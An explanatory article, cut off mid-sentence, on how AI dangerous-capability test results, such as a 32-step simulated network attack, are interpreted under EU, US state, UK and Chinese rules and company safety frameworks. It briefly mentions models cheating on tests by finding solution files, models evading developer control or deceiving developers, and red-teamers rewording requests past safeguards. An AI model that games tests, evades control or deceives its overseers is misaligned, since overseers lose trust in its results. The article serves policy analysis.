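# Why the same AI model evaluation result can mean different things under different regulatory regimes

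## What a model evaluation result is and how a law comes to read it

In an AI model evaluation, testers give a model a set of tasks and score what it does. Developers, government institutes and independent testing firms run evaluations to learn what a new model can do. Some evaluations test whether a model could contribute to severe harm, for example by helping someone break into a company's network or build a biological weapon. Governments increasingly rely on evaluations. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 post on OECD.AI, reports that eleven jurisdictions have followed the UK and the US in setting up a public body that tests AI models. The EU, China and the US have nonetheless chosen quite different ways of regulating these models.

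Several authorities can therefore review the same test result and may reach different conclusions. One might require the company to strengthen its protections before release. Elsewhere, the company might only have to publish the finding, or might have no duty at all. Some of this disagreement is about law, but some comes from how people interpret the result before they apply the law.

### Kinds of test

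A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm. In cybersecurity, the simplest kind is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports results from such challenges for a model from the US company Anthropic, along with results from a harder kind of test, the cyber range. Capture-the-flag challenges isolate single skills, but a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines, so the institute built a simulated corporate network on which a model must complete 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control. It estimates that the same attack would take humans about 20 hours.

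Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a model behave harmfully or to defeat its safeguards. Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help: trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and limits on access. Red-teamers often work by trial and error, rewording a request until the model complies, and their result may be a list of ways past the safeguards rather than a percentage. Usage of the term varies. The EU's code of practice for AI developers lists red-teaming as a method of model evaluation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the EU, the UK and the US, distinguishes red-teaming from the capability tests it covers.

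Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. To measure it, researchers need human participants and a comparison, such as between people with the model and people with only internet search. A cyber range does not measure uplift. If a model completes an attack on its own, that is alarming, but it does not show how much a novice or a professional criminal would gain from using the model.

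### What a model can do and what its users can get from it

A model that refuses to help with an attack may still be able to carry one out. For this reason, developers often keep a version with few or no safeguards, sometimes called "helpful-only". Tests on that version show what the model can do, while tests on the version customers receive show what the safeguards let users do. The difference between the two results is a rough measure of how effective the safeguards are. Both results matter because safeguards can fail. Users find ways around them, and anyone who obtains the model's parameters can try to train the refusals away.

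The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), an EU code that companies can follow to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act, asks developers to compare the risk when protections are in place to the risk when the model is "fully elicited". Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, further training or repeated tries. Definitions differ a little: in the Code, elicitation is meant to measure the full range of what a model can likely do, and it must at least match what the relevant attackers could manage. The International Network asks only for a level of elicitation that suits the purpose of the test, which is not always the upper limit.

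Suppose testers set a model a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. The model completes the attack in 4 of 10 runs with its safeguards removed, and in 0 of 10 with them on. The test and the model are invented, but the numbers are realistic, since Claude Mythos Preview completed the UK institute's range in 3 of its 10 attempts.

### The parts of a result

The score "4 of 10" is only one part of a result. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) breaks an evaluation down into elements that include the exact system under test, the conditions in which it ran, the task, the grader, the metric and the statistical analysis. The International Network's guide and the EU code call for much the same information. The following list applies these elements to the invented example.

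| Part | What the record needs | The invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact name and version | One version throughout |
| Tasks | What the model had to do, and in what setting | A 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network |
| Elicitation | Prompts, settings, computing budget, further training | The same in both sets of runs |
| Tools | Software and network access | The same in both sets of runs |
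| Safeguards | On or off, and any attempts to get past them | Removed in one set, on in the other |
| Grading | Who or what decides that a run succeeded, and by which rule | A run succeeds only if the model completes all 32 steps |
| Number of runs | Attempts at each task | 10 in each set |
| Score | The count or average | 4 of 10; 0 of 10 |
| Uncertainty | A range around the score | About 17% to 69%; 0% to 28% |

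A reader who lacks any of these can badly misread the result. The model version is easy to overlook, since companies keep adjusting a model under the same name. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations from Britain's AI safety agency* reported that a later checkpoint (saved state) of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one had finished it in 3. A score for Mythos Preview is therefore ambiguous unless the checkpoint is specified.

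How attempts are graded matters just as much. The AI Security Institute scored the same ten attempts by the earlier checkpoint in two ways, reporting 3 complete attacks and an average of 22 steps out of 32. A model that always stopped at step 31 would score zero on complete attacks. This is one reason the International Network wants testers to keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, and why Samwald and colleagues require at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

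Many published results fall short of this standard, particularly on uncertainty. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) cites a survey of over 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its January 2026 announcement of a draft guide, the US standards agency NIST says consistent practice in the field is only beginning to emerge.

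### How much ten runs can show

The ranges in the last row of the table are 95% Wilson intervals, a standard way to put a margin of error around a small number of passes and fails. With $k$ successes in $n$ runs, and $z = 1.96$, the interval runs from the lower to the upper value of

$$\frac{1}{n+z^2}\left(k + \frac{z^2}{2} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4}}\right)$$

If testers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the model's true long-run success rate on that task. The interval is about 17% to 69% for 4 successes in 10 runs, and 0% to about 28% for 0 in 10.

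The four successes show that the model can complete this attack with safeguards removed. How reliably it can do so is much less clear, since the result fits a success rate anywhere from one in six to two in three. The zero successes with safeguards on do not establish that the safeguards hold, because a model that succeeded once in every ten attempts over the long run would still fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. When there are no successes, the upper end of the interval is $z^2/(n+z^2)$, so testers would need 73 straight failures to bring it below 5% and 381 to bring it below 1%.

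The two intervals also do not test the difference between the two conditions, and their overlap, from 17% to 28%, does not settle whether there is one. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts like these, gives a p-value of about 0.09. If the safeguards had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 9% of the time, and most researchers would want that figure below 5%. The logs might help more here than extra runs. A result of 0 of 10 could come from ten flat refusals at the first step, which would be good evidence that the safeguards work, or from ten attacks that got to step 30 and then failed, which would be rather worrying.

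The intervals also leave out some sources of uncertainty. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), a robotics paper that used the same formula, cautions that it takes the tested system as given, treats the runs as independent, and does not allow for bias in which checkpoint the testers picked. In the invented example, all twenty runs use a single simulated network, so the intervals cannot cover how the model would do on a different one. The choice of statistical method also matters. NIST reanalysed results from 22 leading models and found that a more elaborate statistical model often gave a more precise account of the uncertainty than current techniques. Arawjo's software, which picks a suitable method for each set of results, reports no statistics below 15 samples, so it would not give an interval for either half of the example.

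### From the measurement to a legal consequence

A model evaluation can lead to a legal consequence in four steps. Testers measure something, someone infers from the measurement what the model can do, someone judges how much risk that capability creates, and a law either attaches a consequence or does not. The people involved rarely keep these steps separate, but authorities who agree on the measurement can disagree at any later step.

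The measurement is the count under the recorded conditions. It can be wrong. The International Network warns of software bugs, providers that serve a degraded copy of the model, and models that cheat, for instance by finding a solution file left in the test environment. Experts can settle most disputes about such errors by reading logs or repeating runs, and regulators with very different philosophies could accept the same answer. They might still disagree about which count matters. In the EU code, "model" generally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including advanced versions with few or no safeguards. Given the same test report, an official who cared only about the product on sale would start from 0 of 10, while one who cared about the underlying model would start from 4 of 10.

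Inferring a capability is harder because it requires a claim about behaviour outside the test. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) and the EU code both distinguish internal validity, which means that a result is accurate within the test setting, from external validity, which means that it is a fair guide to behaviour elsewhere. A result can be internally valid without being externally valid. The UK institute concluded from tests on its own cyber range that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access to the network. It declined to claim more because the range had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that cyber evaluations include defenders who can detect and counter an attack.

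Failures need to be interpreted as cautiously as successes. The first version of Mythos Preview that the institute tested did not complete a second range, which simulated industrial control equipment. Because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-network part, the institute did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. The Decoder later reported that Mythos Preview had cleared both ranges, which supported that caution. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the institute's more general warning against treating any single benchmark result as a precise measure of capability.

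Suppose that everyone accepts the narrow inference: without its safeguards, the invented model can sometimes take over a weakly defended network. How dangerous is that? The test runs alone cannot supply an answer. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected harm from one type of attack as

$$E[H] = N \times P \times h$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts per year, $P$ the probability that an attempt succeeds and $h$ the harm from each success. The range result bears mainly on $P$, and only as a proxy, since success in a simulation is not a direct estimate of success in real crime. The other two terms have to come from elsewhere, such as crime data and damage estimates. Anterola and colleagues then multiply the harm by a factor for how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for access through a public interface, less than 1 for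 access restricted to approved users, and possibly more than 1 if anyone can download the model. They offer their numbers as illustrations only, but the structure is useful: the expected harm can change a great deal while the score stays exactly where it was.

What a result means also depends on what the person judging the risk is looking for. Anterola and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds in the safety policies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and found that the same capability could meet OpenAI's "High" level without meeting Google DeepMind's threshold. OpenAI's wording concerns what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's concerns the additional harm to expect. These are company policies, but two legislatures could easily make the same two choices in law.

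The consequence of a result depends on the legal text. Under the EU code, a company that judges a risk unacceptable must reduce it before going ahead. Officials elsewhere could agree that the risk is unacceptable and have no rule that lets them stop a release. A law can also require a company to hand over its test results whatever they turn out to be, so the duty applies even if nobody has decided whether 4 of 10 is a lot.

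## Which models and risks each law covers

A regulator can act on a test result only if a law covers both the model and the kind of risk the test concerned. Timing also matters, because some duties begin only when a company puts a model on the market. Laws differ in which models and risks they cover and in when their duties begin.

### The regimes and their legal force

The EU's AI Act is binding law, and its safety duties for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models, gained the power to enforce those duties a year later. Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among the signatories of the code's safety chapter, according to a comparison of frontier AI laws by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.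 Meta declined to sign. The Act still binds companies that don't sign the code, and they must show the Commission by other adequate means that they comply.

Three US states have passed laws on "frontier" models, meaning models trained with very large amounts of computing power. California's SB 53 came first and took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended final version on 27 March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill New York's legislature originally passed would have barred companies from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a bad enough test result could have stopped a release. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* calls the removal of that ban perhaps the most significant change. The final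 law concentrates on transparency and reporting.

Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Most of it resembles the California law, but *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes one large addition, a requirement that big developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits and the duty to publish a frontier AI framework (a company's written account of how it handles severe risks) start in 2028.

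At the US federal level, testing is voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has agreements with major developers to test models before release. CAISI focuses on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). In June 2026, the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) called for another voluntary scheme, in which companies can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Officials finalised the scheme in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). Later that month, six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety, which *Six AI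 Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments.

The UK AI Security Institute likewise depends on companies' cooperation. China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of August 2023, are binding and apply to services that a company offers to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities.

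### Who falls within the thresholds

The EU and the US states both use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, as a rough proxy for how capable the model is. A common estimate is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and $D$ the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data comes to about $1.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations. That is above the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ but well below the states' threshold of $10^{26}$. With the same data, a developer would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach the states' threshold. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also uses $10^{26}$ for its safety duties.

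The states add a second test, based on revenue. Most of their duties apply only to a "large" frontier developer, meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The table shows how the laws would apply to four hypothetical developers.

| Training compute | Revenue last year | EU safety duties | US state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 \times 10^{24}$ | $50 million | None, unless the Commission adds the model | None |
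| $3 \times 10^{25}$ | $2 billion | Yes, unless the Commission exempts the model | None |
| $2 \times 10^{26}$ | $200 million | Yes, unless the Commission exempts the model | Basic duties |
| $2 \times 10^{26}$ | $2 billion | Yes, unless the Commission exempts the model | Full duties |

The third row matters most for test results. *California SB 53* (2025) requires a smaller frontier developer to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Only a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. The smaller company could therefore run the cyber test, see its model succeed in 4 of 10 runs, and publish nothing about the result. If it did discuss the model's catastrophic risks, it could not make materially misleading statements.

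Companies that only use, host or build on someone else's model are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. California's law has no such location requirement or research exemption.

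Compute is a practical dividing line because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and outsiders can estimate the figure. SB 53 requires state officials to weigh both considerations when they review its definitions each year. But compute is a weak guide to what a particular model can do. California's legislature acknowledged in the law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. If a small, efficient model completed the attack in 4 of 10 runs, it would still fall outside all three state laws.

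In the EU, a test result can help bring a model within the law. The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold, and the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII include benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities. The US executive order relies on test results more directly. It instructs officials to build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". This avoids the weakness of compute as a proxy, but a company cannot tell from its own score of 4 out of 10 whether its model would qualify, because the benchmark is secret. The designation also leads only to a voluntary process.

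### The lists of risks

All three state laws concern "catastrophic risk" and define it in almost identical words. The risk must be of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and the incident must involve a frontier model doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something on its own that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
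- evading the control of its developer or user.

The laws also exclude some risks. A risk does not count if it comes from information that people can already get in much the same form from a textbook or another source that is not a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). The exclusion does not apply if the only other source is a rival company's chatbot.

The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that signatories are also expected to identify other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives examples that range from major accidents to harm to democratic processes. Unlike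 the states' closed list, the EU list is therefore open-ended.

The difference is clearest for manipulation. Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people to discuss a ballot measure with the invented model, and the model changes more minds than trained human campaigners do. In the EU, the code's description of harmful manipulation covers the strategic distortion of beliefs across large populations. A signatory might say that its model persuaded people with accurate arguments, which is hardly distortion. Someone would have to read the transcripts to settle that, but the finding would clearly be relevant to a risk that the company has to assess.

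In California, the same finding would probably have no legal significance. Persuasion is not on the law's list of risks, and a swung election causes no obvious casualties or property damage. Manipulation could count only indirectly. A model that tricked people out of their money on its own initiative might be committing theft by false pretence, which the law lists, and a model that deceived its developer might be evading control. CAISI's stated focus would not include the ballot finding either. In China, the security assessment deals largely with the content of a model's answers, so officials might object to particular statements in the transcripts without considering how many people the model had persuaded.

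Both lists include cyberattacks, but their wording differs, which affects which tests matter. The EU code covers help to human attackers as well as automated attacks. The state laws cover cyberattacks only where the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". In the invented test, the model carried out all 32 steps itself, which fits both descriptions. An uplift study, by contrast, might find that novices break into twice as many networks with the model's help as with internet search alone. That result is plainly relevant to cyber offence under the EU code, but it may fall outside SB 53's definition because the novices were directing the attack.

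The state laws cover the risk that a model gives a human expert-level help with a biological weapon, but they cover a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. SB 53 does not define meaningful oversight. If a criminal picks a target and starts the model but then leaves it unsupervised, a developer has to decide for itself whether the attack counts.

### When duties begin

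The European Union's AI Act contains two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) excludes models that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research and development, so a company that intends to sell its model could not normally rely on it. Article 2(8) matters more for commercial developers because it excludes research, testing and development activity on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Testing in real-world conditions falls outside this exclusion. According to Recital 25, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the exclusion extends to product-oriented work, and the Act should not undermine research and development.

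Read literally, Article 2(8) excludes the hypothetical cyber test from the Act when the testers run it, as long as the company has not released the model. The company still cannot ignore the result, because once it places the model on the EU market, it must evaluate the model and deal with its systemic risks. If it has signed the code, it must also send the AI Office a model report before placing the model on the market. A dispute arose in 2026 over how far the exclusion protects a company whose test affects outside systems.

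The Act is less clear about models that a company uses internally without selling them. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that a case can be made for applying the Act as soon as a company deploys a system internally, or when people in the EU use the output of a system that runs abroad. Recital 97 offers some support for both sides. It says the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company would have a good argument for exemption if it used an unreleased model to summarise its own meetings, but a weaker one if the model wrote much of the code for a product that the company sells.

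The state laws are clearer on this point. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model. Its transparency report is due when it deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party. Giving the model to outside testers does not count. A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. New York and Illinois have similar rules.

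This duty covers only risks that arise from the company's internal use, such as a model getting around its overseers and attacking a network. It doesn't cover the risk that a criminal will misuse the released product. It also applies only to assessments that exist, so a company that had made none would have nothing to send. However, the law requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it assesses and manages the risks of internal use, and to follow that framework.

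### Whether the invented result is a regulated finding

Suppose the invented model took $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train and its developer had revenue of $2 billion last year. The developer is in the bottom row of the earlier table. The model's cyber result, 4 of 10 with safeguards removed and 0 of 10 with them on, would have the following status in December 2026.

| Regime | Model on sale there | Model in internal use only |
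|---|---|---|
| EU | Regulated, as evidence on cyber offence | Disputed |
| California | Regulated, if it forms part of an assessment under the company's framework | Regulated, if it forms part of an assessment of internal-use risk |
| New York and Illinois | Not yet; similar to California once their duties take effect | Not yet; similar to California once their duties take effect |
| US federal government | No duty; the company may share it | No duty; the company may share it |
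| UK | No duty; the company may share it | No duty; the company may share it |
| China | Largely outside what the security assessment covers | Outside the Interim Measures |

The conditions in the California row give the company considerable influence over the answer. SB 53 requires a large developer to define the thresholds at which a capability could pose a catastrophic risk, and to summarise its assessments under its framework. If the company's framework uses simulated network attacks to measure catastrophic cyber risk, the 4 of 10 result belongs in the transparency report. A company whose framework relied on a different test might argue that the range result was ordinary research and did not need to be summarised. In the EU, a signatory would find that harder to argue, because the code requires it to assess cyber offence regardless of its own framework. A company that had not signed the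 code could propose another method but would have to persuade the Commission that the method was adequate.

### How often other countries attach consequences to a finding

Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines what such governments have done. Its sample includes the EU but excludes the US and China. It counts a jurisdiction as hosting a frontier developer only if a company based there has trained a model above California's compute threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. By that standard, France and Canada host none, since published estimates put Mistral AI's and Cohere's models below the threshold.

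The study covered provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required model developers to evaluate their models. Several governments have set up bodies that can run evaluations, but almost all of them lack the power to act on what they find.

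The 22% figure is a share of provisions, so it does not show how often a given test result would lead to legal action, and one strong statute can matter more than a dozen strategy documents. The finding about evaluation duties is more relevant to the invented result, because in most of these places a developer would have no legal duty to run the cyber test, and a public institute that ran it could usually only report the score. Prohibitions would seldom fill this gap, because they target what someone does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. A model that completes the attack in 4 of 10 runs would usually break no rule until someone used it against a real network.

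## How risk thresholds turn a score into a verdict

Hospital laboratories also have to turn measurements into verdicts. To find out whether an antibiotic will work, a laboratory measures the lowest concentration of the drug that stops a patient's bacteria from visibly growing. A doctor can't do much with that number until someone compares it with a cut-off. Most laboratories take their cut-offs from either the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI) in the US or the European Committee on Antimicrobial Susceptibility Testing (EUCAST).

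These bodies sometimes class the same reading differently. CLSI's 2025 tables class *E. coli* and related bacteria as susceptible to the antibiotic meropenem at 1 mg/L or below and resistant at 4 mg/L or above. For infections other than meningitis, EUCAST's 2025 tables class them as susceptible at 2 mg/L or below and resistant above 8 mg/L. A reading of 4 mg/L is therefore "resistant" under CLSI's cut-offs but "susceptible, increased exposure" under EUCAST's, which means the drug should still work if the patient gets enough of it.

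Much of this difference comes from the dose. CLSI's cut-offs are based on 1 gram every eight hours, while EUCAST's upper limit is based on 2 grams every eight hours, given slowly. Both bodies would agree about the bacteria, but the verdict depends on how doctors will use the drug. Cut-offs for AI evaluations also depend on assumptions about how people will use a model, and those assumptions are much less settled.

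### Capability, harm and acceptable risk

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must act. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes it as the point where specific capabilities would pose severe risk and require new protections. A harm threshold is an amount of damage, such as a number of deaths. An acceptance criterion is a rule for deciding whether the risk that remains after safeguards is low enough to go ahead. The table applies all three to the invented model, which completed a simulated network attack in 4 of 10 runs without safeguards and 0 of 10 with them.

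| Type | Question | What it needs besides a score | Most relevant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Can the model do this? | A rule for how many successes count, and a view of how realistic the test was | 4 of 10 |
| Harm threshold | How much damage could follow? | Who would attack, how often, and what each success would cost | 4 of 10, but only as a clue to the success rate |
| Acceptance criterion | Is the remaining risk low enough? | Evidence about safeguards, the release plan and a chosen limit | 0 of 10 |

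Most companies write their capability thresholds in words, although these are the thresholds that look closest to a test score. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's voluntary safety policy, has a "High" level and a "Critical" level for cyber capabilities. A model can reach High by automating either complete attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. The invented model took over a weakly defended network. A security expert would have to judge whether that network was "reasonably hardened", and extra runs on the same network would not settle the question.

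The ailabwatch blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the High threshold for biology does not specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices to create a threat or all of them. Two evaluators could therefore agree on every number in the same study and still disagree about whether the model meets the threshold.

Anterola and colleagues propose a more exact trigger for cyber capabilities. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once its model's rate of complete attacks on the UK institute's 32-step range was distinguishable from zero. The testers would fix the computing budget and the number of runs in advance. To allow for noise, they would calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval, a more conservative alternative to the Wilson interval, and check whether the interval's lower end was above zero.

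This rule is weaker than it seems, because the lower end of that interval is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once. For 1 success in 10 runs, it is about 0.25%. In practice, any success would count, and the invented model's 4 successes would easily be enough. The verdict would therefore depend heavily on the number of runs. A model with a true success rate of 5% has about a 40% chance of completing the range at least once in 10 runs, and about a 92% chance in 50.

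### When the evidence is unclear

Companies also need a policy for results that fall near a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, says the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported an earlier case, in which OpenAI's score on a capture-the-flag exercise rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Neither figure was a threshold, but OpenAI began planning as though each new model could reach the High risk level.

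The same approach had larger consequences in 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. One way to reach Critical is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It reached a firm verdict only on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* stated that the model met the Critical threshold.

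Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) handles uncertainty with earlier "alert thresholds", which are meant to flag that a model may reach a critical capability level before its next full assessment. Crossing one leads to closer analysis and a response plan. Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, reports that the model reached the alert threshold for cyber but not the critical level. An ambiguous result might therefore count as a crossing at OpenAI and as a reason to investigate at Google DeepMind.

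Once a model crosses a threshold, the company has to judge the remaining risk. Google DeepMind considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, what other public models can do and how often people have tried similar misuse. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. Neither company defines "acceptable" numerically, and Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. For the invented model, someone would have to decide whether 0 successes in 10 runs is good enough when the true success rate could be as high as 28%.

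### What the laws fix

The three US state laws set a harm threshold. They define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve one of the kinds of model behaviour the laws list.

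This definition sets the size of the harm but not how probable it must be. A one-in-ten chance of a billion-dollar attack is presumably material and a one-in-a-billion chance presumably is not, but the laws don't specify a cutoff. They also don't specify what score on what test would make a risk foreseeable, so a developer has to decide both itself.

Companies' own policies tend to start from far larger harms. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's legal framework uses the much lower figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves SB 53's definition to a separate compliance framework. A company could therefore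 truthfully report that a model falls short of catastrophic risk under its voluntary policy, even though the model might still pose catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

The EU code requires signatories to define their own risk tiers for each of the four risks it lists, rather than setting a fixed number of deaths or dollars. The tiers must be measurable and based at least partly on the model's capabilities, and at least one must lie beyond what the model can currently do. Signatories must then explain how they use the tiers to decide that a risk is acceptable, and they must include a safety margin. As METR notes, they must also justify that decision in the model report they send to the AI Office.

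OpenAI's legal framework shows what such tiers look like. In cyber offence, Tier 1 covers help comparable to public resources, and possibly technical help with known attack methods. Tier 2 resembles the High threshold, and Tier 3 repeats the Critical one. But the public document contains no worked-out tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach there exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may address these risks better than evaluations beforehand. That may be right, but the code requires tiers for manipulation. OpenAI may have given the AI Office more detail than it published.

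The EU and the states therefore both let companies set their own capability thresholds, and differ mainly in what they check afterward. In the EU, a company has to defend its reasoning to the AI Office, which can question whether a tier is set sensibly. The states mostly check whether the company did what it promised. According to METR, even in the annual audits that Illinois will require, the auditor checks whether the developer followed the required processes, not whether its models are safe.

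### One score under different companies' commitments

A large developer's promises in its frontier AI framework are legally binding in the three states. In California, breaking one can cost up to $1 million per violation. Anterola and colleagues observe that the law penalises a developer for not following its own framework, rather than for missing a threshold shared with other companies.

Suppose two Californian companies get the same result, 4 of 10 with safeguards removed. In its framework, Company A promises that before it sells any model that has completed the range, an outside team will try to break the safeguards. Company B's framework requires this check only if the model would add severe harm. Company B analyzes the likely attackers and losses, concludes in good faith that the added harm is too small to require the check, and documents its reasoning. Both companies then release their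 models without the outside check. Company A has violated the law and Company B probably hasn't, although their models are equally capable.

There is a reasonable case for letting companies set their own risk thresholds, because nobody yet knows which tests best predict real harm, and a legislature that wrote one score into law might soon regret it. But this also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, since specific ones are easier to check, easier to break and harder to argue about. New York's requirement for more detailed frameworks may reduce this problem a little. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk limits what a company can claim about its model, but it doesn't require a strict threshold.

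The real frameworks differ in much the same way as those of Companies A and B. OpenAI's High threshold depends on capability and Google DeepMind's on "additional expected harm at severe scale", so a model can cross the first without crossing the second. For example, a model might be able to automate attacks on well-defended companies but cost so much to run that few criminals would use it, in which case the added harm might be small.

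Despite this contrast, Anterola and colleagues think both thresholds aim at roughly the same danger, large-scale attacks on defended targets. Google DeepMind kept its cyber wording when it updated its framework in April 2026, but OpenAI's legal framework describes Tier 2 as substantial uplift to "small organizations" through the removal of bottlenecks. This wording specifies who benefits, which the High threshold does not. The gap between the companies is therefore somewhat narrower in the document that binds OpenAI in California than in its voluntary policy.

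The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy lists no capability threshold for cyberattacks. Its listed thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. An earlier version described cyber operations as a possible danger but left the threshold undecided, and version 3.0 dropped the category in February 2026.

Two releases in April 2026 showed the practical effect. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step range in 2 of 10 runs. OpenAI classified it as High, added safeguards and launched a programme of trusted access. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 runs in the later of its two tests, and Anterola and colleagues judge that it would have met OpenAI's definition of High. Anthropic's scaling policy had no cyber threshold, so the result triggered nothing under it. Anthropic still restricted the model to selected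 organisations, as Epoch AI describes in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

### From a success rate to expected harm

To compare such thresholds, Anterola and colleagues translate them into expected harm, the product $N \times P \times h$ of yearly attempts, success probability and harm per success. The harm that AI adds is the difference between a world with the model and a world without it:

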